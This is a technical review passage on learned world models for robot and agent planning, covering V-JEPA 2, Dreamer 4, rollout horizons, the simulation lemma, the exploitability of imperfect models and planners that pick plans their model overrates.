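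During execution, the system can compare each new state with the model's prediction. A sound deterministic model never makes a wrong prediction, so with reliable sensors a single mismatch shows that an assumption is false. The system should then stop using the model. If it planned again with the same model, it would find the third package still at A and try to load it again. This monitoring detects the problem only after an action has failed, which is too late if failures are unacceptable.

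To prevent the first failure, someone has to suspect that weight matters, but they do not need to know the limit. If the records include the total weight on the truck before each Load, the recorded values are 0 and 400 kg, and N-SAM permits Load only when the weight is within that range. Before the third Load, the truck already carries 800 kg, so the model forbids it and the planner makes two trips.

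Testing can partly protect against limits that nobody suspects. If 299 plans for randomly chosen jobs all succeed, the user can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of plans for such jobs fail. This conclusion does not require realisability, but the tests must use the real environment, and failures there must be tolerable. It also applies only to the same mix of jobs, so the user has to test again if customers start sending heavier packages.

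## What do neural world models gain, and how do planners use them?

Every learner described so far has needed a list of facts, either supplied by a person or invented by an algorithm. A neural world model can learn directly from camera images and motor commands. Some of these models predict the next image pixel by pixel. A latent world model instead predicts features, the numbers that a neural network computes from an image. Nobody has to decide in advance which facts matter, but the features have no names, so a person can't identify an action's preconditions by reading them.

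### Building a latent world model

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) built a latent world model for a robot arm from two networks, an encoder and a predictor.

The encoder, which learned from over a million hours of internet video, turns images into features. During training, patches of each clip were hidden, and the network was trained to predict their features from the visible patches. Because it predicts features instead of pixels, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the position of every blade of grass. For each frame, the encoder outputs a 16 × 16 grid with 1,408 numbers per cell, or about 360,000 numbers in total. The frame itself has only 197,000 colour values, so the features are not a compressed image.

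The team then froze the encoder and trained the predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video. An action consists of seven numbers: the changes in the gripper's position (three), its orientation (three) and its opening (one). Given the features, arm states and actions up to step k, the predictor outputs ẑₖ₊₁, its estimate of the next frame's features zₖ₊₁. Training minimises

average over k of ‖ẑₖ₊₁ − zₖ₊₁‖₁ + ‖z̃₃ − z₃‖₁

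where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. The estimate z̃₃ looks two steps ahead, so the predictor has to work from its own estimate of z₂. Planners need such chains of predictions, called rollouts. The recordings included failed attempts, and the training used no rewards or task labels.

The encoder has to stay frozen here because, if both networks could change, the encoder could minimize this loss by giving every image the same features, and the predictor would always be right. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, describe two ways to avoid this collapse: using features from an encoder trained earlier, or training both networks together with an extra loss term that keeps the features of different images apart.

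### Searching for actions

The user specifies a goal with an image, for example a photograph of the cup in its final place. The encoder computes the goal's features, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted result is close to them. It usually searches with the cross-entropy method (CEM). Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, use it as follows for a simulated robot arm:

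1. Draw 100 random action sequences. Each covers five control steps and consists of 40 numbers.
2. Run the predictor five steps forward for each sequence.
3. Score each sequence by the smallest distance between its predicted features and the goal's features.
4. Keep the ten best sequences, and compute the mean and spread of each of the 40 numbers.
5. Draw 100 new sequences from that narrower distribution. Stop after three rounds.
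6. Execute the first control step of the final mean, take a new image, and plan again.

Model predictive control (MPC) means replanning after every step or every few steps, which can make up for an inaccurate score. In one of Assran and colleagues' tests, the correct movement was 10 cm but the score was best at about 5 cm. A robot that replans can cover the remaining distance in later steps.

A latent model has no preconditions, so it predicts a result for every action. CEM therefore always returns a plan, even if the goal image shows something impossible, whereas a planner with a sound symbolic model can return none. The distance between features can also be misleading. Hu and colleagues point out that it may not reflect an object's position and orientation, which success in moving the object depends on.

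### Training a policy inside the model

CEM is slow because it runs a new search before each action. Planning with V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds per action on one graphics card. Planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes per action, even though the planner tested only a tenth as many candidates.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, avoid this search by using the world model to train a policy. Their system, Dreamer 4, first learns a world model from 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play. From the same recordings, it learns a policy that imitates the players and a predictor of rewards, such as the reward for obtaining an item. It then improves the policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model. The policy chooses actions, the world model predicts the results, and the reward predictor scores them. Another network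 estimates the rewards that would come after the rollout ends. The policy does not play the real game until the final test.

The test was to collect a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. A planner that takes 16 seconds per action would need more than four days. Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of 1,000 one-hour episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. An imitation policy built on a pretrained vision-language model made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. An earlier Dreamer system, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), had found diamonds without human data, but it practised in the real game.

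Dreamer 4 learned twenty tasks. During the test it received a fixed sequence of them leading to the diamond, so it did not have to work out the intermediate steps. A task outside those twenty would need a new reward and more training. Some systems combine a policy with planning. *LeWAM* (2026), for example, presents a single model that can act directly as a policy or evaluate sampled actions before choosing one.

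### What expressiveness buys

A STRIPS model might describe grasping as one action with the preconditions "gripper empty" and "object within reach". But to pick up a cup, a robot may have to put one finger inside it and close the gripper around the rim, and the facts that make this work are hard to list. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li et al., 2026) lists contact and motion among the things robots need to predict and cannot learn from language alone.

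Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2 on arms in two laboratories that were absent from its robot data. They compared it with Octo, a policy pretrained on over a million robot trajectories:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so a result of 80% is compatible with a true rate between about 58% and 92%. For pick-and-place, the robot had the help of two intermediate images as well as the final goal. The team also had to try several camera positions by hand, because the model cannot reliably infer the direction of a movement when the robot's base is out of view.

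A later model does not need intermediate images, but it is less reliable. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors on 23 datasets from 12 kinds of robot. Given a single image of the final state, their largest model succeeded in 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place trials on a real arm. The policy π₀.₅, which received text instructions instead, succeeded in 5%, 0% and 53%. Zholus and colleagues suspect that π₀.₅ lifts poorly because its training data focus on pick-and-place.

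Neural models can also learn from video without action labels, whereas a safe symbolic learner can do little more than memorise such data. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 on all their Minecraft video but supplied the actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours. On one measure of similarity between predicted and real frames, the model achieved 85% of the improvement that full labelling brings, and on another it achieved all of it. When the labels covered only the game's main world, the model still achieved 76 to 80% of the improvement in two other worlds that look very different. The network generalises from labelled to unlabelled scenes without a proof that the same rules apply, and the tests measured image similarity rather than whether plans succeeded.

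A latent model's predictions are also harder to check. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) notes that such models produce no readable image. Zholus and colleagues trained a separate network to turn predicted features into video, but that network also has to generate the frames between predictions, so a convincing video does not prove that the prediction was right.

### How far ahead a short rollout can guide the planner

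These success rates do not show why the remaining attempts failed. Alrasheed and colleagues investigated this with predictors for five frozen encoders: V-JEPA 2, its successor V-JEPA 2.1, VideoMAEv2, VideoPrism and DINOv2. They used Meta-World, a simulator in which a robot arm opens drawers, presses buttons and pushes objects. They tested control on sixteen tasks and used four of these, which involve doors and drawers, to measure how far ahead the models could guide a planner.

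The measurement starts at some point in an expert's successful demonstration. The model predicts the results of the expert's next actions and of 100 random action sequences. The target is the image that the expert reached L steps later. The score of a sequence a is

J(a) = min over k = 1, …, K of [1 − cos(ẑₜ₊ₖ(a), zₜ₊L)]

where K is the length of the rollout and cos is the cosine similarity between predicted and target features. The plannable range is the largest tested L at which, on average, at most 10% of the random sequences score better than the expert's.

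With five-step rollouts, the range was ten steps for V-JEPA 2.1 and DINOv2 and five for the other three. The only distances tested above five were ten and twenty, so a range of ten means the model passed at ten and failed at twenty. The expert needed 16 to 53 steps to complete each of the sixteen tasks. Recordings from a real robot gave ranges of zero to five steps, although those steps have a different length.

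For V-JEPA 2.1, the share of random sequences that beat the expert depended strongly on the length of the rollout:

| Rollout | Target 5 steps ahead | Target 10 steps ahead | Target 20 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.5% | 5.2% | 32.9% |
| 10 steps | 0.5% | 0% | 15.7% |
| 20 steps | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |

Enlarging the predictor from 3.75 million to 305 million parameters made its predictions more accurate but left the range at ten steps. Training on five-step rollouts instead of single steps raised the range from five steps to ten, but training on longer rollouts did not extend it further. A search with ten times as many candidates still failed in all 60 attempts at three difficult tasks.

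Zholus and colleagues, by contrast, found that planning improved steadily as they increased training compute, with predictors of up to eight billion parameters. No model could push an object towards a target until its training had used about 10²² arithmetic operations. The two findings are compatible because Alrasheed and colleagues held the rollout at five steps, while Zholus and colleagues allowed longer plans for harder tasks. More accurate predictions can help a robot handle objects, but they do not make a five-step rollout reach a target twenty steps away. The predictor's design also matters. In *Slot-JEPA* (2026), replacing V-JEPA 2.1's predictor raised planning success from 35% to 58% without changing the features or the score.

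### Why a perfect model can still fail

A short rollout can lead a planner to choose the wrong action even if every prediction is correct. In the delivery truck example, suppose the truck is at A, the package is at B, and the goal image shows both at C. The planner looks one step ahead and counts how many of the two are in the right place. Driving to C scores one and driving to B scores zero, so the truck drives to C without the package. With a three-step rollout, the correct route ends with the package still on the truck at C, which also scores one and so ties with driving straight to C. The rollout needs four steps to include the delivery, which scores two.

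Robot arms face the same problem when they must move away from the target position to grasp an object. In Meta-World's drawer-closing task, with the target twenty steps ahead, about 75% of the random sequences scored better than the expert's when the rollout was five steps long, and none did when it was twenty steps long.

Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator to separate this problem from prediction errors. The planner saved the simulator's state, tried each candidate sequence and then restored the state, so every prediction was exact. The score was the true distance of the hand, the gripper opening and the object from their target values. The targets came from an expert demonstration and moved forward as the robot progressed. Using five-step rollouts, the planner succeeded in 92% of episodes with targets five steps ahead and 41% with targets twenty steps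 ahead. The learned model achieved 40% with the more distant targets.

The drop from 92% to 41% comes from combining a short rollout with a score that rewards closeness to the target. None of the predictions were wrong, so a better world model would not remove the drop. A score that measures progress could help. Dreamer 4's estimate of later rewards is one such score, although it is learned and can be wrong.

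### Closer targets or longer rollouts

Alrasheed and colleagues then tested V-JEPA 2.1 on complete tasks, with 320 episodes per setting. In "pure imagination", the planner sees only the first image and then relies on its own predictions.

| Target | Rollout | New images | Relative computation | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final image | 5 steps | None | 1 | 23% |
| Final image | 5 steps | Every step | 1 | 30% |
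| Final image | 30 steps | None | 6 | 36% |
| Final image | 30 steps | Every step | 1 | 47% |
| Final image | 30 steps | Every step | 6 | 52% |
| Expert subgoals 5 steps ahead | 5 steps | Every step | 1 | 76% |

With five-step rollouts, replanning from new images raised the success rate by only seven percentage points. New images correct the planner's estimate of the current state, but the rollouts are still too short to reach the goal. Thirty-step rollouts, which are long enough to reach the goal in many of the tasks, raised the success rate to 47%. To keep the amount of computation the same, the planner tested only 17 candidates per round instead of 100.

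Nearby subgoals helped most, but they require an expert demonstration of the same episode, with every object in the same starting position. The planner finds the demonstration image that best matches the current scene and aims for the one five steps later. The learned model still contributes, because an untrained predictor with the same kind of subgoals succeeded in only 0.8% of episodes in an earlier comparison. But a robot facing a new task has no such demonstration, and Alrasheed and colleagues describe generating subgoals without one as an open problem. The final image also came from the same episode. When it was taken from another episode instead, where the objects could be in other positions, success with the larger thirty-step search fell from 52% to 32%.

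A policy can reduce the search by proposing a few sensible actions. When the world model chose among eight proposals from a fine-tuned robot policy, success on the sixteen tasks rose from 65% to 77%. This gain also relied on expert subgoals. On four tasks with new objects or movements, success stayed near zero because the policy rarely proposed a useful action.

Without subgoals, the planner must use longer rollouts, so the model's accuracy matters again. On eight tasks with targets twenty steps ahead, a twenty-step rollout in the exact simulator solved 46% of episodes, compared with 29% for the learned model with the same amount of computation. Prediction errors may explain part of this gap, though the two planners also used different scores. In pure imagination, extending the rollout from five to thirty steps reduced success at closing a door from 85% to 35%.

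## How far ahead can a plan be trusted when the model is slightly wrong?

Longer rollouts let a planner reach distant goals, but they also give prediction errors more time to grow. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of predicting each step correctly, and errors at different steps are independent. The probability that it gets all N steps right is 0.99^N, which is about 95% for five steps, 60% for 50 and 37% for 100. As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, this probability falls below one half at 69 steps.

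This is only an illustration, because a model's errors are rarely independent. If the truck model is wrong only about the road from B to C, plans that use that road always fail and all others work. One error can also cause others. The model makes its second prediction from its first, so a mistake can lead it into states unlike any in its training data. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) calls these states "fake inputs". Errors sometimes cancel, too. If the model places the truck at B when it is at C, the model is correct again once the truck has driven to A.

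When a model predicts positions or features, nearly every prediction is slightly off, so what matters is how fast the error grows. Let e be the largest error in a single step, and let L be the factor by which one step can stretch an existing error. The error after K steps is then at most

e × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1))

*Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of this form, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the growth rate to earlier work by Asadi and colleagues. With e at 1 mm and 50 steps, the bound is 10 mm if L is 0.9, 50 mm if L is 1, and more than a metre if L is 1.1. A peg sliding into a tapered hole has a low L because the walls guide it back. A cup that a robot pushes with one finger has a high L because a small offset makes it turn away.

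Predicting in fewer, longer steps can make predictions further ahead more accurate. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compared two models on robot recordings that neither had seen in training. One needed up to 16 short steps to predict two seconds ahead, and the other used a single long step. The short-step model was more accurate up to one second ahead, and the long-step model was more accurate beyond 1.5 seconds.

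### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in their work on E3, uses the error in a model's predictions to bound the difference between a policy's value in the model and its value in the real environment. It measures prediction error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If Load succeeds 90% of the time and the model predicts 91%, the distance is 0.01.

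Let δ be the largest such distance over all states and actions. Assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and that the model has the correct reward function. If J(π) is the expected discounted return of policy π in the real environment and Ĵ(π) is its return in the model, then

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ δ × γ/(1 − γ)²

A short proof follows the two runs side by side:

1. Both runs start in the same state. One can pair their random outcomes so that, while they are in the same state, they separate with probability at most δ per step. The probability that they have separated by step t is therefore at most tδ.
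2. Until they separate, both runs earn the same rewards. Afterwards, their rewards differ by at most 1 per step. The expected difference at step t is at most tδ, and discounting multiplies it by γᵗ.
3. The sum over all steps is δ × (γ + 2γ² + 3γ³ + …), which equals δγ/(1 − γ)².

With the effective horizon h = 1/(1 − γ), the bound becomes δ × h(h − 1), so it grows roughly with the square of the horizon. Over a longer horizon, the model can make more errors, and each error can affect more later rewards. Without discounting, the bound for a run of H steps is δ × H(H − 1)/2, and *Dual-Frontier* (2026) gives an example that comes close to it when δ is small. An error in the reward function has a smaller effect because it does not change later states. If each reward is off by at most r, these errors add at most r × h.

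The lemma overestimates the error at long horizons, because its bound, tδ, eventually exceeds 1, the largest possible probability. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) replaces tδ with 1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ, so the predicted and real distributions over states still share at least (1 − δ)ᵗ of their probability after t steps. With δ at 1%, they share at least 60% after 50 steps, the same figure as before but without assuming independent errors. This condition is much stronger than 99% accuracy on average, because the 1% limit has to hold for every action in every state.

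Adding up the rewards again gives a tighter bound on the value error:

B = δh(h − 1) / (1 + δ(h − 1))

The table compares the two bounds for δ = 0.01:

| Effective horizon | Highest possible return | Original bound | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

At a horizon of 1,000, the original bound is about ten times the highest possible return and so provides no information. The tighter bound grows with the square of the horizon at first and later only in proportion to it, and it never exceeds the highest possible return.

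Lobel and Parr prove that no better bound exists under these assumptions. Suppose a truck earns 1 per day and never breaks down, but the model gives it a 1% chance each day of breaking down for good. At a horizon of 100, its real value is 100 and its value in the model is 50.3, so the error exactly equals the bound.

If the model's estimate of each policy's value is off by at most B, a planner that chooses the policy with the highest estimate loses at most 2B compared with the best policy. This is because the model may overestimate the chosen policy by up to B and underestimate the best one by up to B. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) shows that the planner still chooses the best policy if its true value exceeds that of every other policy by more than 2B.

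### Why a slightly wrong model misranks some policies

An inaccurate model does no harm if it still ranks policies in the right order, and a more accurate model does not always lead to better choices. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a latent world model, whose one-step errors differed by a factor of seven, on a task with two rooms. At the longer of two goal distances, planning with either of the two most accurate versions did worse than acting at random.

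*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines two models as exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. That is, there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π′) > J₂(π)

where J₁ and J₂ are the values under the two models. One of the two can be the real environment.

Suppose the truck can reach C by a bridge or a detour. The detour always works but takes one extra step, so with γ = 0.9 it is worth 0.9 if a successful bridge crossing is worth 1. The bridge works 85% of the time in reality and 95% of the time in the model, and if it fails the delivery is lost. A planner using the model chooses the bridge (0.95 against 0.9), but the detour is actually better (0.9 against 0.85). If the bridge worked 70% of the time in reality and 80% in the model, the model would still be off by 10 points, but the planner would correctly choose the detour.

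The paper's main theorem is that on any policy set containing an open subset, every non-trivial, non-equivalent pair of models is exploitable. The terms have the following meanings:

- An open subset contains some policy together with every policy that differs from it by small enough changes in the action probabilities.
- A model is trivial if it gives every policy the same value.
- Two models are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order.

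The proof uses gradients. A gradient lists how much the value changes when each of the policy's probabilities increases slightly. Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities, one for taking the bridge and one for using a quick method of loading:

| Change to the policy | Effect in reality | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge probability up 1 point | −2 | −1 |
| Quick loading probability up 1 point | +1 | +1 |
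| Bridge up 2 points and quick loading up 3 points | −1 | +1 |

The model correctly rates the bridge as bad and quick loading as good, but it underestimates how bad the bridge is. It therefore rates a change that combines the two as an improvement. The change actually makes the policy worse, so the policies before and after it are a misranked pair.

Such a change exists wherever the two gradients are non-zero and point in different directions, even if the difference is tiny. Otherwise, the gradients point in the same direction throughout the open subset. In a finite environment, a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities. The behavior of such a function on an open subset determines its behavior everywhere, so the agreement must extend to all policies. The two models would then be equivalent, which the theorem's assumptions rule out.

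The problem remains even if we consider only good policies, because the theorem also covers the set of policies whose value is within a fixed margin of the best. It covers the set of nearly deterministic policies too.

### The safe horizon

Most users can tolerate a small ranking error. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore calls two models ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, each model prefers a different one by more than ε. This cannot happen if the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

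H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

Here H is the safe horizon, δ is the largest total variation distance between the two models over all states and actions, and ε is the tolerated disagreement in total discounted reward. Rewards again lie between 0 and 1 per step.

The formula follows from the tighter bound B. If one model valued π above π′ by more than ε, and the other valued π′ above π by more than ε, the two margins would add up to more than 2ε. But their sum equals the difference between the models' values for π plus the difference for π′, with suitable signs. Each difference is at most B, so the sum is at most 2B. Exploitation by more than ε is therefore impossible when B ≤ ε, and solving B = ε for the horizon gives H.

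For ε = 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ:

| Worst-case error δ | Safe horizon, ε = 1 | Safe horizon, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 3.7 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 11 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 32 |

Reducing the error by a factor of 100, from 0.01 to 0.0001, extends the safe horizon only from 11 to 101 steps. This is partly because the tolerated disagreement, ε, is fixed while the total reward grows with the horizon. If the user instead tolerates 10% of the highest possible return, the same formula gives horizons of about 12 and 1,100 steps.

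The choice of ε also depends on the task. If the truck receives a single reward of 1 for a delivery, no two policies can differ in value by more than 1, so every policy satisfies a guarantee with ε = 1.

An effective horizon of 11 corresponds to a discount factor of γ = 0.909. Rewards after the first 11 steps still carry 35% of the total weight, so the horizon does not limit the plan to 11 steps.

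The theorem's bound is tight. Suppose the truck can use either of two roads each day and earns 1 for each day it runs. The first road is safe, and the second has a 1% chance per day of wrecking the truck. If the model swaps the two roads, δ is 0.01 and the planner always picks the dangerous one. This mistake lowers the value from 11 to 10 at an effective horizon of 11, and from 101 to 50.5 at an effective horizon of 101.

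### How much the theorem proves

The main theorem proves that a misranked pair of policies exists, but not that a planner will choose the worse one. Even if it does, the loss may be negligible, because the gradient argument works with arbitrarily small changes to a policy. Experiments are needed to determine how often planners exploit their models.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares the bound with actual gaps in an environment with three states and an effective horizon of 10. The policies in this comparison have one adjustable probability:

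| Model's relation to the true one | δ | Largest ranking error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same ranking | 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
| Exploitable | 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |
| Exploitable | 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |

The model with the largest δ caused a much smaller ranking error than the one with δ = 0.64, so a particular model's worst prediction error is a poor guide to how badly it ranks policies.

The main theorem also does not cover finite policy sets. This gap matters because a finite environment has only finitely many deterministic policies, and one of them is always optimal. A planner that considers only deterministic policies may therefore have a model that ranks them all correctly. The paper gives an example with three policies that every possible model ranks in the same order, but it does not establish when this happens in general. The safe horizon applies to every policy set, including finite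 ones.

Both theorems assume finitely many states and actions, whereas a camera-based model predicts continuous features. Total variation distance also suits such models poorly because it ignores how far a prediction is from the real outcome. If a deterministic model predicts that a cup will land one millimetre from its real position, the distance is 1, the same as if it had predicted another room. With δ = 1 and ε = 1, the safe horizon is only 2.

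*On Training in Imagination* (2026) gives a version of the simulation lemma for deterministic environments that measures how far off a prediction is. This version requires γ × L × (1 + P) < 1, where γ is the discount factor, L is how much the environment can amplify a small difference between states, and P is how strongly the policy reacts to such a difference. If γ is 0.99 and L is 1, then P must be below about 0.01, so the policy can barely respond to what it observes.

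Finally, δ is the worst-case error over all states and actions, and users of neural models rarely know it. Measuring it would require testing every action in every state, including states missing from the training data. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that needs only the average error over the states and actions the policy visits in the model. That average differs for each policy, so low error on the training data does not guarantee that it is low for a given policy. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a version based on the training data, but it adds a penalty for how much the policy differs from the one that collected the data.

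### Planning with a shorter horizon on purpose

When the model is inaccurate, a planner may do better by looking less far ahead, even if the user cares about the distant future. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) separates the discount factor used for planning from the one used to judge the result, and bounds the loss by two terms. The first is the loss from ignoring later rewards, which is at most the difference between the two effective horizons. The second is the loss from model errors, which grows at least with the square of the planning horizon and shrinks as the learner receives more data.

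An experiment tested this on 1,000 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. The learner estimated each model from 5 to 50 trajectories of ten random actions. The policies were judged with a discount factor of 0.99, an effective horizon of 100, but the best discount factor for planning was on average below 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three. The best discount factor rose with more data.

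Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting. With a discount factor of zero, the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so errors in the predicted next state cannot mislead it. With a longer horizon, more policies can look optimal, including some whose estimated values are high because of chance patterns in the data. The user can choose a horizon without knowing δ. Jiang and colleagues split the data, planned with one part at several discount factors, and evaluated the resulting policies in a model learned from the rest. This worked almost as well as the best fixed discount factor for each amount of data.

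A short horizon has its own risks. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a reliable short rollout does not establish safety over a longer period. A planner that looks three steps ahead cannot account for the truck running out of fuel in eight steps, however accurate its model is.

### Why a sound action model keeps the right ranking

A sound action model avoids harmful misranking in a different way, an inference from the definitions of soundness and exploitability. Under the definition of soundness that Juba and colleagues use, a plan the model permits passes through the same states in the model and in reality, so its rewards and value are the same in both. If one permitted plan ranks above another in the model, it is also better in reality. This holds for plans of any length because no error accumulates.

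The exploitability theorem still applies to the full set of policies, which includes plans that the model forbids. To compare these plans, one can treat a forbidden action as leading to a dead end with no further reward. If rewards are never negative, the model may then underestimate the value of a forbidden plan, but it never overestimates the value of any plan. Suppose the bridge to C is completely reliable, but the records show only the detour. The model forbids the bridge, so the planner misses the better plan and takes the detour, which is worth exactly the predicted 0.9. Pessimistic neural models are designed to have a similar one-sided error.

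The ranking is only as reliable as the assumptions behind soundness. In the example with the unrecorded weight limit, the model ranks the seven-action plan above the nine-action plan, although only the longer one works.

When outcomes are random, the horizon is limited again, because a safe learner can only estimate their probabilities. In the earlier Load example, 10,000 recorded attempts narrowed the success rate to within about 0.014 of the estimate. If this is the largest error in the model, the safe horizon for ε = 1 is between nine and ten steps. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, and the safe horizon grows roughly with the square root of 1/δ. Doubling the horizon therefore takes about 16 times as much data.

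## What happens when a planner searches hard in an unverified model?

A planner in a learned model compares many candidate plans and keeps those with the lowest predicted cost. Some of these plans only look good because the model underestimates their cost. The exploitability theorem in the previous section proves that misranked plans exist, and a search for the lowest predicted cost tends to find them.

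Suppose the delivery truck has one good route, which takes 10 hours, and many bad ones, which all take 13. The model's estimate for each route is off by a random amount, normally distributed with a standard deviation of one hour. The more bad routes the planner considers, the more likely it is to choose one:

| Bad routes considered | Average estimate for the best-looking bad route | Chance of choosing a bad route |
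|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 hours | 2% |
| 10 | 11.5 hours | 10% |
| 100 | 10.5 hours | 32% |
| 1,000 | 9.8 hours | 59% |

The model is equally accurate in every row. But the estimate for the best-looking of 1,000 bad routes is on average more than three hours too low. Smith and Winkler described this effect in 2006 and called it the optimizer's curse.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, give a formula for it. If N plans have similar true costs and independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the chosen plan looks better than it is by about

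σ √(2 ln N)

For 1,000 routes this gives 3.7 hours, compared with the exact average of 3.2. Going from a thousand candidates to a million raises the result by only 41%, while doubling σ doubles it. An error that all candidates share does not matter, because it leaves their order unchanged.

The formula applies to a planner that fixes its candidates in advance. CEM instead draws each round of samples around the best of the previous round, so it can move step by step towards plans that the model scores too highly.

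A longer search also has more chances to find a good plan, so in practice more search can help or harm. The table doesn't show this benefit because its candidates always include the good route. A sound action model avoids the harm because it never overrates a plan as long as its assumptions hold.

### Executing the plan after every round

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how often a longer search makes a plan worse. They used latent world models released by other teams, starting with DINO-WM and LeWM. They tested DINO-WM on Wall, where an agent must pass through a door into another room. They tested LeWM on TwoRoom, a similar navigation task, and on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube.

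Each plan has 25 actions. CEM samples 300 action sequences per round, keeps the best 30 and stops after 30 rounds. Normally, the agent executes only the final plan, but Tian and colleagues reset the simulator and executed the current plan after every round. They did this on 148 problems for Wall and 200 for each of the other tasks.

| Task | Success at the best round | Success after 30 rounds | Solved at some round | Of these, failed by the final plan |
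|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 56% | 39% | 122 | 64 (52%) |
| Cube | 68% | 64% | 152 | 25 (16%) |
| TwoRoom | 80% | 77% | 165 | 12 (7%) |

On Wall, success peaked after 11 rounds of search and fell to 28% when the search ran for 60 rounds. Over the usual 30 rounds, the predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200 on all three tasks, so the plans kept improving by the model's measure.

Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it reaches the goal but it fails when executed. The name comes from adversarial images, which an optimiser adjusts until a classifier confidently mislabels them. The last column gives the planner's adversarial rate, which is the percentage of problems that the final plan fails, out of those that the plan solved after at least one round. This rate can be much larger than the drop in success, because the search also turns some failing plans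 into successful ones.

The test also covered three more tasks, a third model called JEPA-WM, and MPPI, a planner that averages sampled action sequences, giving more weight to those with low predicted cost. The adversarial rate was between 14% and 68% in seven of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, and at most 8% in the other six.

On every problem where a comparison was possible, the final plan that failed had a lower predicted cost than the earlier plan that worked. This alone is weak evidence that model errors caused the failures, since CEM lowers the predicted cost on most problems. Tian and colleagues therefore executed 50 candidates from single rounds on Wall. At round 10, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates also appeared in their true costs. At round 20 only 44% did, so by then CEM was choosing mostly based on model error.

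### Why the model cannot flag these plans

An obvious remedy is to use the model to flag suspicious plans. Tian and colleagues tried several warning scores on problems that CEM had solved at an earlier round. They measured each score by its AUROC, the probability that a random failing plan gets a more suspicious score than a random working one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Warning score | Wall | Cube |
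|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance of the predicted end state from the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |

The planner has already selected plans whose predicted end state looks like the goal, whether or not the plans work. The predicted end state of a failing plan also looks realistic. It was as close to the training data as a real image is in all but one case on Wall and in 95% of cases on Cube.

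The size of the actions is a slightly better signal of failure. Some failing plans on Wall use larger actions than any in the training data, and scores based on this reach 0.61 and 0.63. Tian and colleagues also clipped every sampled action to the training range. On Wall, this lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 37% and raised success from 39% to 52%. On TwoRoom, it lowered the adversarial rate from 7% to 1%, but success fell from 77% to 70%. On Cube, where only 3% of the actions were out of range, the adversarial rate stayed at 16% because the model mispredicts whole sequences of individually ordinary actions.

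### A labelling error behind the worst results

The large actions on Wall suggest a fault in the training data. In the images, the agent moves two units per unit of action, but its recorded position changes by only one. DINO-WM learned both rates, so it predicts only half the position change an action actually causes, and CEM found plans that exploit this error. The model's error on held-out data looked normal because those data contained the same fault.

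After further training on corrected positions, CEM's success on Wall rose from 39% to 82% and its adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%. In a smaller test, the same training on the original positions raised success only to 42%. The most striking result therefore comes largely from a fixable data error. Four of the seven combinations with high adversarial rates are on Wall. The error cannot explain the other three, which include a 47% rate for LeWM on Reacher, where the planner controls the joints of a simulated arm.

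### Is CEM more robust than other planners?

According to Tian and colleagues, researchers have compared planning in a learned model to an adversarial attack since at least 2018. In 2019, Boney and colleagues showed a case where the true return fell from round to round while the predicted return stayed high. Their model used state variables rather than image features.

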